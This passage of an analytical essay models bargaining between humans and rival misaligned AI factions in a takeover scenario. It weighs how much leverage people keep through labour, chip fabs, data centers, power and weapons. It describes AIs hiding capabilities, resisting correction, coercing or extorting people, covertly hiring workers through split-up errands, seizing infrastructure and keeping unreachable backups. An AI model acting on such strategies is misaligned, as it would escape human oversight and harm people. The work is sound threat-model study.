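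These are promises to share the winnings after the war, when the winner may no longer need its ally, and an AI whose power is rising cannot easily make such promises believable. Humans could ask for their share in advance, but then the limit on what they could get falls again. In the contest of 100 against 100, a faction that gave up more than 1 unit of its strength for 1 unit of help would enter the war weaker than its rival. Humans could collect roughly what they contribute before the fighting, and they would have to trust the faction to deliver the rest afterward.

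Humans might also sell their neutrality. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyzes auctions in which each buyer suffers if a rival gets the object, and shows that the seller can collect payment even from buyers who don't get it. If the harm is large enough, the seller does best by collecting some payments and selling to nobody. With 45 against B's 40 and *m* = 10, Faction A wins 76 percent of the time if humans stay out and 12 percent if they help B, so it has a strong reason to pay for neutrality alone. A will pay only if it believes that humans would otherwise help B.

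### Comparative advantage

A worker who is worse than an AI at every task may still be worth hiring, because the AI's time is limited and may be worth more on other tasks. Noah Smith, an economics writer, makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, first published in 2024). In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor can produce $200 in the same appointment. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human, even though it is five times better at medicine.

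Mohseni accepts the argument but says it shows only that θ is below 1. To stay above the baseline, humans must add more than x_h, the share they need. In Smith's example, the AI produces $2,000 alone and $2,200 with the doctor, so θ is about 0.91. The doctor adds about 9 percent, which falls just short if x_h is 0.1. If the AI had ten times as much computing power earning the same return, the doctor would add about 1 percent.

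Smith expects a richer economy to pay more for human work, and he imagines customers readily spending $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. But his argument assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists among his worries that AI might come to own itself. A faction that wanted only more computers would not buy haircuts. Still, a falling human share need not mean a falling standard of living. If humans contributed 1 percent and needed only half a percent to live as well as before, trade could keep them above the baseline. The dispute is about whether the share humans contribute, 1 − θ, shrinks faster than the share they need, x_h.

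Smith's argument also requires that something limit the amount of AI without limiting humans, a condition he stressed when he reposted the argument in 2026 because many readers had missed it. Computing power meets this condition, since human brains do not run on chips, but energy and land do not. If more energy could be turned into more AI, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith therefore favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy or land.

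Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), objects that the theory of comparative advantage takes the workers' existence for granted. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them. In Mohseni's terms, x̄ had risen above 1 − θ, so sustaining the worker cost more than the work was worth.

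### Humans might be cheap to keep

Economic growth might make the human share so small that it would hardly matter to an AI. If *s* rose to a million, humans could restore their old standard of living with a millionth of the resources.

Mohseni agrees that growth makes humans easier to satisfy, but that alone does not give an AI a reason to satisfy them. When θ is 1 and γ is 0, the most an uncaring AI would give is zero, which is less than any positive x_h. Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not hand over $77 merely because he can afford it. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the energy needed to keep 8 billion people alive at about 800 gigawatts. It argues that an AI would use the energy this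 way only if it preferred human survival to everything else it could do with that energy.

A better version of the objection assumes that the AI cares a little about human survival. The AI safety group Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, losing it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A very slight preference for human survival could then be enough for the AI to spare people. The notes give around a 70 percent chance that such a preference exists and is strong enough, though they describe the whole subject as very speculative. They also estimate that about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, partly because killing people might help the AIs to win.

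This seems to contradict Mohseni, who finds that a fully independent AI must be almost perfectly aligned. The results differ because they assume different numbers. Mohseni's AI gives human welfare a weight α and its own output a weight 1 − α. If its bargaining power is nearly total, humans reach the baseline only if α is above κ/(κ + *s*/e). With κ at 100 and *s* at 10, the threshold is 0.96. Raising κ to 1,000 raises it to 0.996, but if *s* also grows tenfold, to 100, the threshold stays at 0.96. If κ is 100 and *s* is a billion, so that humans need a billionth of the resources, the threshold is about three ten-millionths. The value of α depends on the units for welfare and output, so only the direction of these changes means much. The required α approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources grows faster than human needs shrink, and approaches 0 if human needs shrink faster.

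Rivalry makes it riskier for an AI to spare humans. One exception Redwood Research lists is AIs in an industrial race that they cannot coordinate to slow down. An AI that gave up a substantial part of its resources to protect people could fall behind, and it might lose a war because of a month's delay that would be trivial for an AI without rivals. A faction with a mild liking for humans might therefore abandon them during the contest, when they would most want something in return for their cooperation. However, killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a time.

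### An AI that needs nothing might leave humans alone

In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AIs would have less reason to harm humans as humans lost influence. Modern states seldom see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle, because hunter-gatherers control very little that those states want to change. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

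Barnett considers the objection that AIs could kill humans without hostility, as people kill wild animals by clearing the forests where they live. He thinks humans would fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate and make agreements. AIs may also want a norm against harming the weak, since today's AIs will themselves be weak compared with later ones. And humans may be able to enhance their own abilities.

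Steven Byrnes replies to Barnett that the agreements could amount to extortion. As the AIs stood to lose less from a war and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until the AIs offered humans a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett doubts that extortion would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new value. He expects that people could still get something like a comfortable retirement. He acknowledges that he did not fully defend this view.

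In Mohseni's model, Barnett would be right if the AI could get what it wants without taking anything humans have. In that case δ is 0, and humans keep their old standard of living even if they have nothing to sell. If the AI wants the same land and energy, δ is positive even without violence. Extra production doesn't by itself protect humans, since the AI can keep all of it. Mohseni also agrees that an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm people who care only about consumption. People who also want the power to correct the AI are harder to satisfy, because any AI with a goal has some reason to resist correction.

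The hunter-gatherer comparison is also a poor fit for a contest between AIs. No great power today could win a war by recruiting hunter-gatherers. Humans who could tip the balance between AI factions would be worth recruiting, and for the same reason, a faction that expected them to join its rival might want to disable them first.

Some very unequal partners in biology stay together, such as cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni replies that the stronger partner in these cases either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential job.

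### What the model assumes

Mohseni states several premises that the model does not prove:

- AI's independence, θ, rises with its capability.
- The cost humans can impose, γ, falls relative to what the AI can produce.
- The AI's bargaining power, *p*, rises.
- The human loss from a breakdown, δ, rises.
- For the claim that alignment must become nearly perfect, the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to humans.

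The first premise could fail if new tasks for people kept appearing. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that whether they do depends partly on what developers choose to build. AI that imitates people weakens their position, instead of keeping them indispensable by enabling them to do new things. Brynjolfsson thinks that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to build AI that imitates people. A misaligned faction would have even more, since each task it learned to do without people would reduce what it had to offer them for their cooperation.

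The model also simplifies by treating humanity as one bargaining party in most of its results and by assuming that human cooperation stops abruptly when the human share falls below x̄. Real workers would probably leave or slow down gradually. Mohseni tried two other standard bargaining rules. Under one, there was beneficial trade in 59 percent of the cases tested, compared with 36 percent under Nash's rule, but the alternative rule compares absolute gains, so its result depends on the units used to measure them. Proposition 1 does not depend on the choice of rule.

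Both sides also know θ in the main version of the model. In reality, humans would have to estimate it, and an AI might hide what it can do. A faction that wanted to give humans less in return for their help would claim to be nearly self-sufficient. A faction that feared being shut down would have reason to seem more dependent than it was, and humans might then believe they still had leverage after losing it.

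## Human labor and physical presence

People still do most of the physical work that keeps AI data centers supplied and running. They mine ore, build power stations, lay cables and replace pumps. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debate how much of this work machines could take over. Lee's examples of such work include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. Even where a machine does most of a job, a person often does the rest, such as carrying parts to a factory robot or repairing it when it breaks.

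Human researchers also help AI systems by choosing which experiments are worth running, noticing when a result looks wrong and handling laboratory equipment. A faction trying to improve itself faster than its rival might want their help more than miners'.

### Skilled and directed labor

If a cooling pump fails at a data center and the AI that depends on it cannot diagnose the fault, the AI needs a technician who knows that pump. If the AI can diagnose the fault from a video feed, it needs only someone who can hold a wrench, wear a camera and follow instructions through an earpiece. The technician supplies *skilled labor*, which few other people could provide. The person with the earpiece supplies *directed labor*, which is physical work guided by the AI's knowledge.

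If only ten technicians understand the pump, they can agree to refuse to repair it. An AI that learns what they know can instead direct anyone in the region who can hold a wrench, and that many people cannot agree to refuse. The technicians then have less leverage, even if the repair still takes a human body. Mohseni's θ would not reflect this change, because it measures dependence on humanity as a whole. Humanity's contribution could stay as large as before while the pay for any one person's work fell to the lowest amount a willing stranger would accept.

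Lee doubts that AI will easily learn human skills, because much of what experts know, for example in chip factories, isn't written in textbooks. Cotra expects developers to train AI on the tasks most profitable to automate, and expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

The roles can also be reversed, with a human supplying judgment to a robot that does the physical work. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) describes Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco startup whose remote operators help robots with tasks the robots cannot yet do alone. These operators could live on another continent, so a local strike would achieve little.

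### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened on February 1, 2026, lets AI agents search a list of people by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay when the worker sends proof, usually a photo. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that the software engineer Alex Liteplo created it in a day and a half and launched it with a co-founder, Patricia Tani. The tasks are mostly small. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions checking that a shop's address exists and watering a tree that looks dry. Semafor describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

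People signed up much faster than work appeared. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the site's 303 public listings on February 20, when it reported 539,000 registered workers. Of these listings, 168 were open. One listing can hire hundreds of people, and the 303 together offered 12,049 places, the same as the number of "bounties" (paid tasks) shown on the homepage that day. Press reports of more than 11,000 jobs may therefore have counted places rather than listings. In March, Becher reported more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties, or roughly 50 workers per bounty. Tani said that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, about one for every hundred people who had signed up.

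The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to get hired by AI agents. Rogers asked for $5 an hour and received no offers, then applied for a $10 job posting about a podcast and heard nothing back. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for an AI startup, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when Rogers hesitated. A third job paid 50 cents for each flyer put up, but the contact changed the meeting place while Rogers was in a cab and then had no flyers ready. After two days Rogers had earned nothing, and every task was advertising for AI startups. According to Becher, human founders closely managed some of the supposedly autonomous agents.

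Many of the buyers were not AI agents. About a third of the February listings came through the channels that software uses, and the rest came through the ordinary website. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* found that within a week of the launch, people looking for work had overrun the board meant for AI job offers with advertisements for themselves.

The market looked no healthier by the summer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. Excluding promotional posts and other listings that offered no task left 779. About half of those required physical action, and 72 had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot. In August, two rival sites had four open listings between them.

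RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, showed more than 787,000 profiles in early December, only about 11,000 more than JURIST reported in July. The company now advertises street-sign campaigns, user testing and data collection alongside general errands. *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by the startup investor Y Combinator, lists three staff and mentions an AI-managed laundromat among the company's experiments. RentAHuman's workers also record household chores as training data for robots, so some are helping to build machines that could replace them.

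### What a crowd of workers does to the price

The median pay in the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. The median number of applications was 29, so a requester who received that many could still have hired someone if 28 applicants had withdrawn in protest.

In such a market, the price depends on what the next applicant would accept, and hardly at all on what the work is worth to the buyer. Suppose an AI faction would lose a million dollars each day it waited for a spare part. If two couriers are available and one will carry the part for $110, the other cannot charge $10,000. The couriers could get a share of the million only by agreeing to hold out together, and thousands of couriers would find such an agreement very hard to keep.

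RentAHuman probably exaggerates the imbalance, because signing up is free and many profiles may be idle. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications, about four for each place, compared with 45 registered workers per place. The site also had few buyers, and they wanted little of importance. A faction hiring millions of people would soon run out of the cheapest workers and have to pay more. Some willing workers are also out of reach. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer in Iran, signed up and learned that the tasks were not available there.

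Workers who wanted to boycott a faction would need to know when it was hiring them. In February, 300 of RentAHuman's 303 listings described the requester as human, including all 99 that came through software channels. JURIST describes how an agent could have someone followed by splitting the job into harmless errands. One worker notes when a person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third writes down which car is parked outside. None of them learns the purpose. A faction could use the same method to hire people who would never knowingly help it.

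### How many people an AI population would need

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about a later stage, when robots are much better but cannot yet do everything. Cotra suggests that an AI population might then get by with a few thousand people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do unskilled work. Millions of robots would do nearly everything else, as in the most automated factories today, where a person still picks some things up and puts them down.

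Lee thinks AI would need tens of millions of people, though he later says he does not know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. The tasks left to people would be scattered across the world, and if AI needed something from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine. He adds that if a thousand people were enough, AI could use unreliable robots instead and keep replacing them, and would need no people at all.

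Both estimates depend on how large an economy AI needs and what share of the work robots cannot do. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of a typical job. If the economy needs the work of 500 million people and 1 percent of it is left to humans, AI needs 5 million people. If the economy needs only 5 million bodies and humans supply one in a thousand, AI needs 5,000 people. Most of the difference comes from the size of the economy. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, doubts that AI's chips and energy can be separated from the thousands of other products that go into making them, which favors Lee's larger figure.

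Cotra and Lee estimate how many people AI would need to keep growing indefinitely. A faction that wanted only to win a contest might need far fewer people, because it could use up its stockpiles and let much of the economy decay.

The number determines how many willing people a faction has to find. The table uses a world population of 8 billion and compares each number with the 787,000 profiles on RentAHuman.

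| People a faction needs | Willing people required | Compared with RentAHuman's profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1.3 times as many |
| 30 million | 1 in 267 | 38 times as many |

If a faction needed 10,000 people, a worldwide refusal would fail if one person in 800,000 broke it. If it needed 30 million, a refusal could succeed even if some people broke it, because the faction would have to win over about as many people as live in a medium-sized country. This calculation favors the faction because it ignores where the willing people live and what they can do.

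Coercion also becomes easier as AI needs fewer workers. Cotra notes that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough for a takeover. Controlling 30 million workers would require something like a government, while 10,000 could be held in one guarded town. A camera on every worker's head would also make it much easier to catch forced workers who deliberately worked slowly. Lee hopes that people would not tolerate such an arrangement.

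### What robots can do

Better robots would reduce the number of people a faction needs. Companies shipped tens of thousands of humanoid robots in 2026, though estimates vary widely. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000, and it forecasts more than 50,000 for the full year. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half, while Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report of more than 40,000. Counterpoint's latest count, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), adds more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of over 38,000. Counterpoint counted only 16,000 installations in all of 2025.

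Few of these robots do the work that a data center or a mine would need. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, while manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) reports that groups of robots from the Chinese company AgiBot work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that a two-armed robot on wheels from Galbot passed its acceptance test on a line at the battery maker CATL in March. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

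Forecasters expect this to change quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72 percent of new installations in 2027. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects humanoid robot shipments to pass 510,000 in 2030. Even if each of those robots replaced a worker, that year's shipments would replace less than 2 percent of a workforce of 30 million.

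Cotra and Lee also disagree about what holds the robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their intelligence, in which case better software could make existing machines much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have far better touch and control, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is too expensive to run. He expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialized machines with people who do the last few percent of the work. In that case, a low count of humanoid robots would mean that people were still hard to replace, even if much of the work had been automated.

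### Which labor could move a contest

Two rival factions could hire directed workers from the same pool. If these workers added 5 units of strength to each side in the earlier contest of 45 against 40, the score would be 50 against 45 and the gap would not change. Directed workers would change the outcome only if one faction could hire them and the other could not, for example because a government barred one faction's workers from the country where that faction had its data centers. The government would then hold most of the leverage, and the workers would receive little of what a faction offered for it.

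Workers' leverage also depends on how long the contest lasts. A refusal to work hurts only once stocks run out, so mining and most construction would matter only in a contest that lasted for years. Repair could matter within days. If a storm or an attack cut a data center's power line, a crew that could reach it that night would be worth much more than an equally good crew a week away. While the repair was urgent, even directed workers could be hard to replace, because nobody else would be near enough.

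Skilled people have the best prospects for leverage, since a few of them could give one faction something its rival could not hire elsewhere, like the engineers in the earlier example who helped a follower finish its defenses in time. Researchers who could speed up a faction's improvement might be worth as much while the sides were close. But they work mostly on computers, and METR's review of Anthropic's July models suggests that AI may be able to automate their work before long. A repair crew might keep its value longer, because replacing it takes a reliable robot as well as knowledge of the repairs.

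## Control of chip factories, data centers, power plants and weapons

People currently own and run the advanced chip factories, data centers, power stations and weapons that an AI faction might want. An advanced chip factory would be much harder for a faction to replace than a repair crew. But a faction could also seize any of them and keep using it, which is harder to do with workers. The leverage these assets give humans therefore depends on how long a faction would need to build its own or seize existing ones.

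### Replacement time

Suppose humans control an asset that a faction would need three years to replace. If they refuse to supply it, the faction builds its own, so access is worth no more to the faction than avoiding a three-year delay. Access is worth less if the faction has stocks. With a year's supply in storage, and a replacement begun on the day of the refusal, the delay is two years. A year's warning has the same effect, so humans who threaten to withhold the asset give the faction a reason to start replacing it.

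A delay hurts a faction more if it has a rival. Suppose each year of delay brings a 20 percent chance that the rival wins outright. After three years, the delayed faction's prospects have fallen to 0.8³, or 51 percent, of what they were, so it would give up at most 49 percent of its expected winnings to avoid the delay. A faction without a rival loses only time. The table assumes this lowers its expected winnings by 1 percent a year, which is generous to humans, given how little Redwood Research thought an AI would lose from a delay.

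| Time to replace the asset | Most a faction with a rival would give | Most a faction without a rival would give |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 49% | 3% |
| 1 year | 20% | 1% |
| 6 months | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1 month | 2% | 0.08% |

If better robots cut the replacement time from three years to one month, the limit for a faction with a rival falls from 49 percent to 2 percent, even though humans still hold the asset and it works as well as before. Capturing an asset also counts as replacing it, so if a faction could take over a working power station in a week, the years it would need to build one would not matter.

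### Chip factories

Advanced chip factories, or *fabs*, probably take longer to replace than any other asset that AI depends on. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the research firm TrendForce's estimate of TSMC's share of this contract business, which includes chips of every kind. Production of AI chips seems even more concentrated. When an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked about the various processors in AI data centers, the chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that "all of them are in TSMC".

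This is close to a chokepoint, but there are other suppliers. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. A faction that TSMC refused could turn to an American or a South Korean company. Wei told analysts that changing suppliers takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new supplier's technology, make test chips and wait for factory capacity, though he has an obvious interest in customers believing this. All three companies buy their most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML, the only seller.

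TSMC's managers, the Taiwanese government, ASML and the countries that control exports of chips and equipment could each interrupt the chip supply. Withholding new chips from a faction would therefore be easier than supplying them, because officials who promised chips would need all the other parties to go along.

Wei also said, according to the industry site SemiWiki, that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. TSMC says a whole new generation of chips takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production. TSMC has experienced staff, established suppliers and a budget of more than $60 billion for 2026 alone. A faction starting without these would be slower, unless its engineering was good enough to skip steps that TSMC cannot. TSMC has also committed $265 billion to Arizona and is building or expanding in Japan and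 Germany, so more governments will have an advanced fab on their territory.

A faction could also make do with older chips. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke cautiously cites a comparison in which a newer Nvidia GPU (the type of processor that does most AI work) draws twice the power of its predecessor and does five times the work. By that comparison, a faction limited to the older model would need two and a half times as much electricity for the same output, which is a serious handicap but a much smaller one than having no chips.

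### What the engineers know

Capturing a fab might not be enough to run it, because some of the expertise is unwritten. Economists call this *tacit knowledge*. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people acquire it only by working alongside someone more experienced, because even the best manual leaves something out. The paper adds that tacit knowledge cannot secure a loan, because a lender cannot repossess what is in a person's head. Similarly, a faction that seized a fab could not seize what its workers know.

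In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee considered what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee's intuition was that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee admitted to not knowing the industry well enough to have a strong view.

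Industry practice suggests that the knowledge is hard to move. Before its first Arizona fab opened, TSMC brought hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months of training, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High Skilled Foreign Talent*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends special visas for experienced foreign chip workers, on the grounds that on-the-job training is the best way to pass on what they know. But in both cases, the transfer takes a year or two when the experts cooperate. If all of them were lost at once, rebuilding the knowledge would take decades.

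Knowledge of how to run a fab gives leverage to its engineers, not its owners. If a faction seized the building, the owners would have nothing left to sell, but the engineers could still refuse to help. They could also accept a good offer or give in to threats. A faction would not need all of them, because a few from each specialty might be enough to train others, including AI systems.

Chip companies have their own reasons to write this knowledge down. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip engineering in the age of AI, warns that AI cannot use what experts never recorded. Colleagues used to pick up parts of a departing engineer's knowledge through reviews and shared work. The paper argues that in a company that relies on AI, whatever the engineer did not record is lost, and that if a whole company disappeared, much of its knowledge would too. It recommends that companies record their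 expertise in a form AI agents can use. That would be sensible protection against retirements and bankruptcies, but it would also let a faction copy from files what it would otherwise have to get from thousands of people.

AI might also acquire the knowledge through training or trial and error, as Cotra expects. But experiments in a fab are slow. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc that workers later cut into chips, takes roughly three months to go through all the steps. An AI could run many trials at once and test some steps separately, but thinking faster would not give it the result of a full run any sooner.

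### Chips already installed

A faction cut off from every chip factory would still have the chips it was using. Goedecke finds better evidence that AI chips can last longer than the three-year maximum commentators often cite, and traces that claim to an anonymous Google employee quoted by an anonymous investor. Google has said that some of its AI chips were still fully in use after eight years. In the coolest section of the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95 percent of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent had survived in the best positions and more than 60 percent in the worst. Newer chips run hotter and may not last as long.

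*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that GPUs at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do heavy work for five to six years and lighter work for several more. It assumes that the cooling system lasts 20 years and the power delivery equipment 25. Owners tend to replace chips long before they fail because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A faction that couldn't get newer chips would keep its old ones running.

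These lifetimes assume that somebody repairs the machines. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time between failures in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at 15 to 18 minutes, or 80 to 96 failures a day. If each failure permanently disabled a machine with eight GPUs, half the cluster would be gone in a little over three months. The real decline would be slower because software alone can fix some faults, but many others need someone to take out a part and put it back in. Spare machines would help for a time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which analyzes two and a half years of errors on a large American system, projects that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures.

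With repairs, a ban on new chips would take five years or more to wear a faction down, longer than most contests would probably last. The ban would work much faster if the rival kept growing. Suppose that strength depends on chips alone, that faction A has 45 and faction B has 40, and that humans supply only B. B overtakes A in about two months if it doubles its chips every year, and in about four if it grows by 40 percent a year. These times are the same if A has 450 and B has 400, where 15 units of direct human help no longer made any difference. A ban on both factions would leave A ahead and give humans no influence over the outcome until the machines began to fail.

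Chips also differ from most other supplies in that the seller cannot take them back. A faction that buys five years' worth does not need the seller again for five years. To keep their leverage, humans would have to deliver chips in small batches, and the faction, knowing this, would press for large ones.

### Data centers

Three kinds of control over a data center usually go together, but different parties can hold them. *Legal ownership* is a claim that courts and police will enforce. *Physical access* means being able to walk in and touch the machines. *Working control* means deciding what the machines do. For example, a cloud company may own the building while a contractor's technicians replace parts and a customer's software runs on the processors.

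If an AI faction's programs were running on those processors against the owner's wishes, the faction would control them in practice, though the company would still legally own them. The company could no longer sell the faction the use of the machines, because the faction would already have it. As long as its staff could enter the site and operate the controls, the company could still offer to repair and supply the site or threaten to shut it down. An operator's power to halt its own model is a separate matter. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked over a network and did not need physical access.

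Google's repair system, HardwareDx, shows how software can take control of repair decisions while people keep physical access. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. When a machine fails its tests, HardwareDx analyzes the results, identifies the part that is probably faulty and prescribes a repair. A technician does the work, and the machine goes through the tests again. According to Wen and colleagues, who built the system, more than 95 percent of the parts it flags are faulty, and it finds more than 95 percent of the faulty parts. After six months in more than 50 clusters, it had cut downtime by 18.3 percent for GPUs and 16.1 percent for Google's own chips.

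HardwareDx is a narrow diagnostic tool, so it is no threat in itself. But it would let millions of people do much of the work that once required skilled technicians, by following its directions. Expert technicians still take over after several failed repairs in a row, and they spend months labeling faults on each new type of machine to train the system. A faction that controlled such software would need a few experts for difficult cases but could use almost anyone for the rest.

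A data center under human control also has value to a faction that does not yet have one. Building its own would take the faction months of construction and years of waiting for chips or a grid connection, while a government or company could hand over a finished one in days. Transferring working compute may be the quickest way for humans to strengthen one side. After the transfer, though, they would have little left to bargain with beyond the technicians' access.

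### Power plants

Utilities, governments and private companies control the power stations and the grid. Because electricity arrives continuously, its suppliers keep their leverage after each sale, unlike chip sellers. If a data center loses its supply, it can run on batteries and emergency generators, usually for hours or days.

But electricity has many more suppliers than advanced chips do. A faction that one utility refused might buy from another or generate its own. Some AI data centers already generate their own power. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has run its Memphis site partly on gas turbines next to the building. A faction using gas turbines would still depend on a pipeline company for fuel. A nuclear plant can run for 18 months to two years between refuelings, and solar panels need no fuel, though they need a lot of land and storage. A faction with its own panels and batteries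 would not depend on outside electricity until the equipment wore out, which would take a decade or more.

Replacing a power supply is likely to take less time than replacing a fab, but the time varies from place to place. Where a new grid connection takes years and no gas line is nearby, the local utility might hold as much leverage as a chipmaker. Elsewhere, its refusal might delay a faction by a few months. Cutting power to an entire region would also leave homes and hospitals without electricity, so a faction might doubt a government's threat to do it.

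### Weapons as help to one side

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and governments hold most of the world's other heavy weapons. A faction that began as software on rented machines would have no comparable way to protect its sites from physical attack. A government could guard those sites or attack a rival faction's.

Weapons can matter even when humans' total strength is small, because the damage they do depends partly on how concentrated the target is. Suppose A has a strength of 450 and B has 400, and human weapons could destroy 15 percent of either. An attack on A alone would leave it with about 383, and B would win. An attack on both would leave A with about 383 and B with 340, and A would still win. Humans can therefore choose the winner only by attacking one side, or threatening to. Threatening both factions can at most get each to promise to leave people alone, and it gives the two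 a common interest.

Governments would first have to keep control of the weapons themselves. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it, and Biden left office two months later. It also sets no limit on AI in the systems that detect launches, assess threats or draw up options, so a person might decide based on computer output that nobody could check in the minutes available.

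Other military systems have become more automated since then. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, an American system that uses AI to pick out possible targets in images and other data. In Ukraine, where jamming often breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, some drones can now follow a target by themselves for the last part of the flight. People generally still choose the targets. But the distinction between access and working control applies to weapons as much as to data centers. An army that used a faction's AI to find its targets might be unable to threaten that faction.

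### Threats that would also ruin humans

A threat is credible if the other side believes the threatener would carry it out. This requires that the weapons still work after the faction acts, and that humans then prefer using them to giving in. The faction must also be able to avoid the punishment by complying, because if it expects an attack whatever it does, it has no reason to hold back.

It is hard for humans to prefer carrying out a threat when the weapons would ruin them too. If carrying it out would leave human welfare at 10, against a pre-AI baseline of 100, the human disagreement point falls to 10, and a faction can offer terms worth only 20 and still expect humans to accept. The more the threat would harm humans, the less the faction has to offer them to give it up.

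The economist Thomas Schelling, writing about nuclear strategy, described a way around this by threatening a risk of disaster. Suppose that standing firm carries a 10 percent chance of ruin and a 90 percent chance that the faction backs down and leaves humans with 60. Humans then get an average of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10, or 55, which is more than the 20 on offer. A threat to run this risk is more believable than a threat of certain ruin, which is not believable at all. But it works only if the faction also has a lot to lose. A faction with backup copies in places the weapons could not reach would risk less than the people threatening it.

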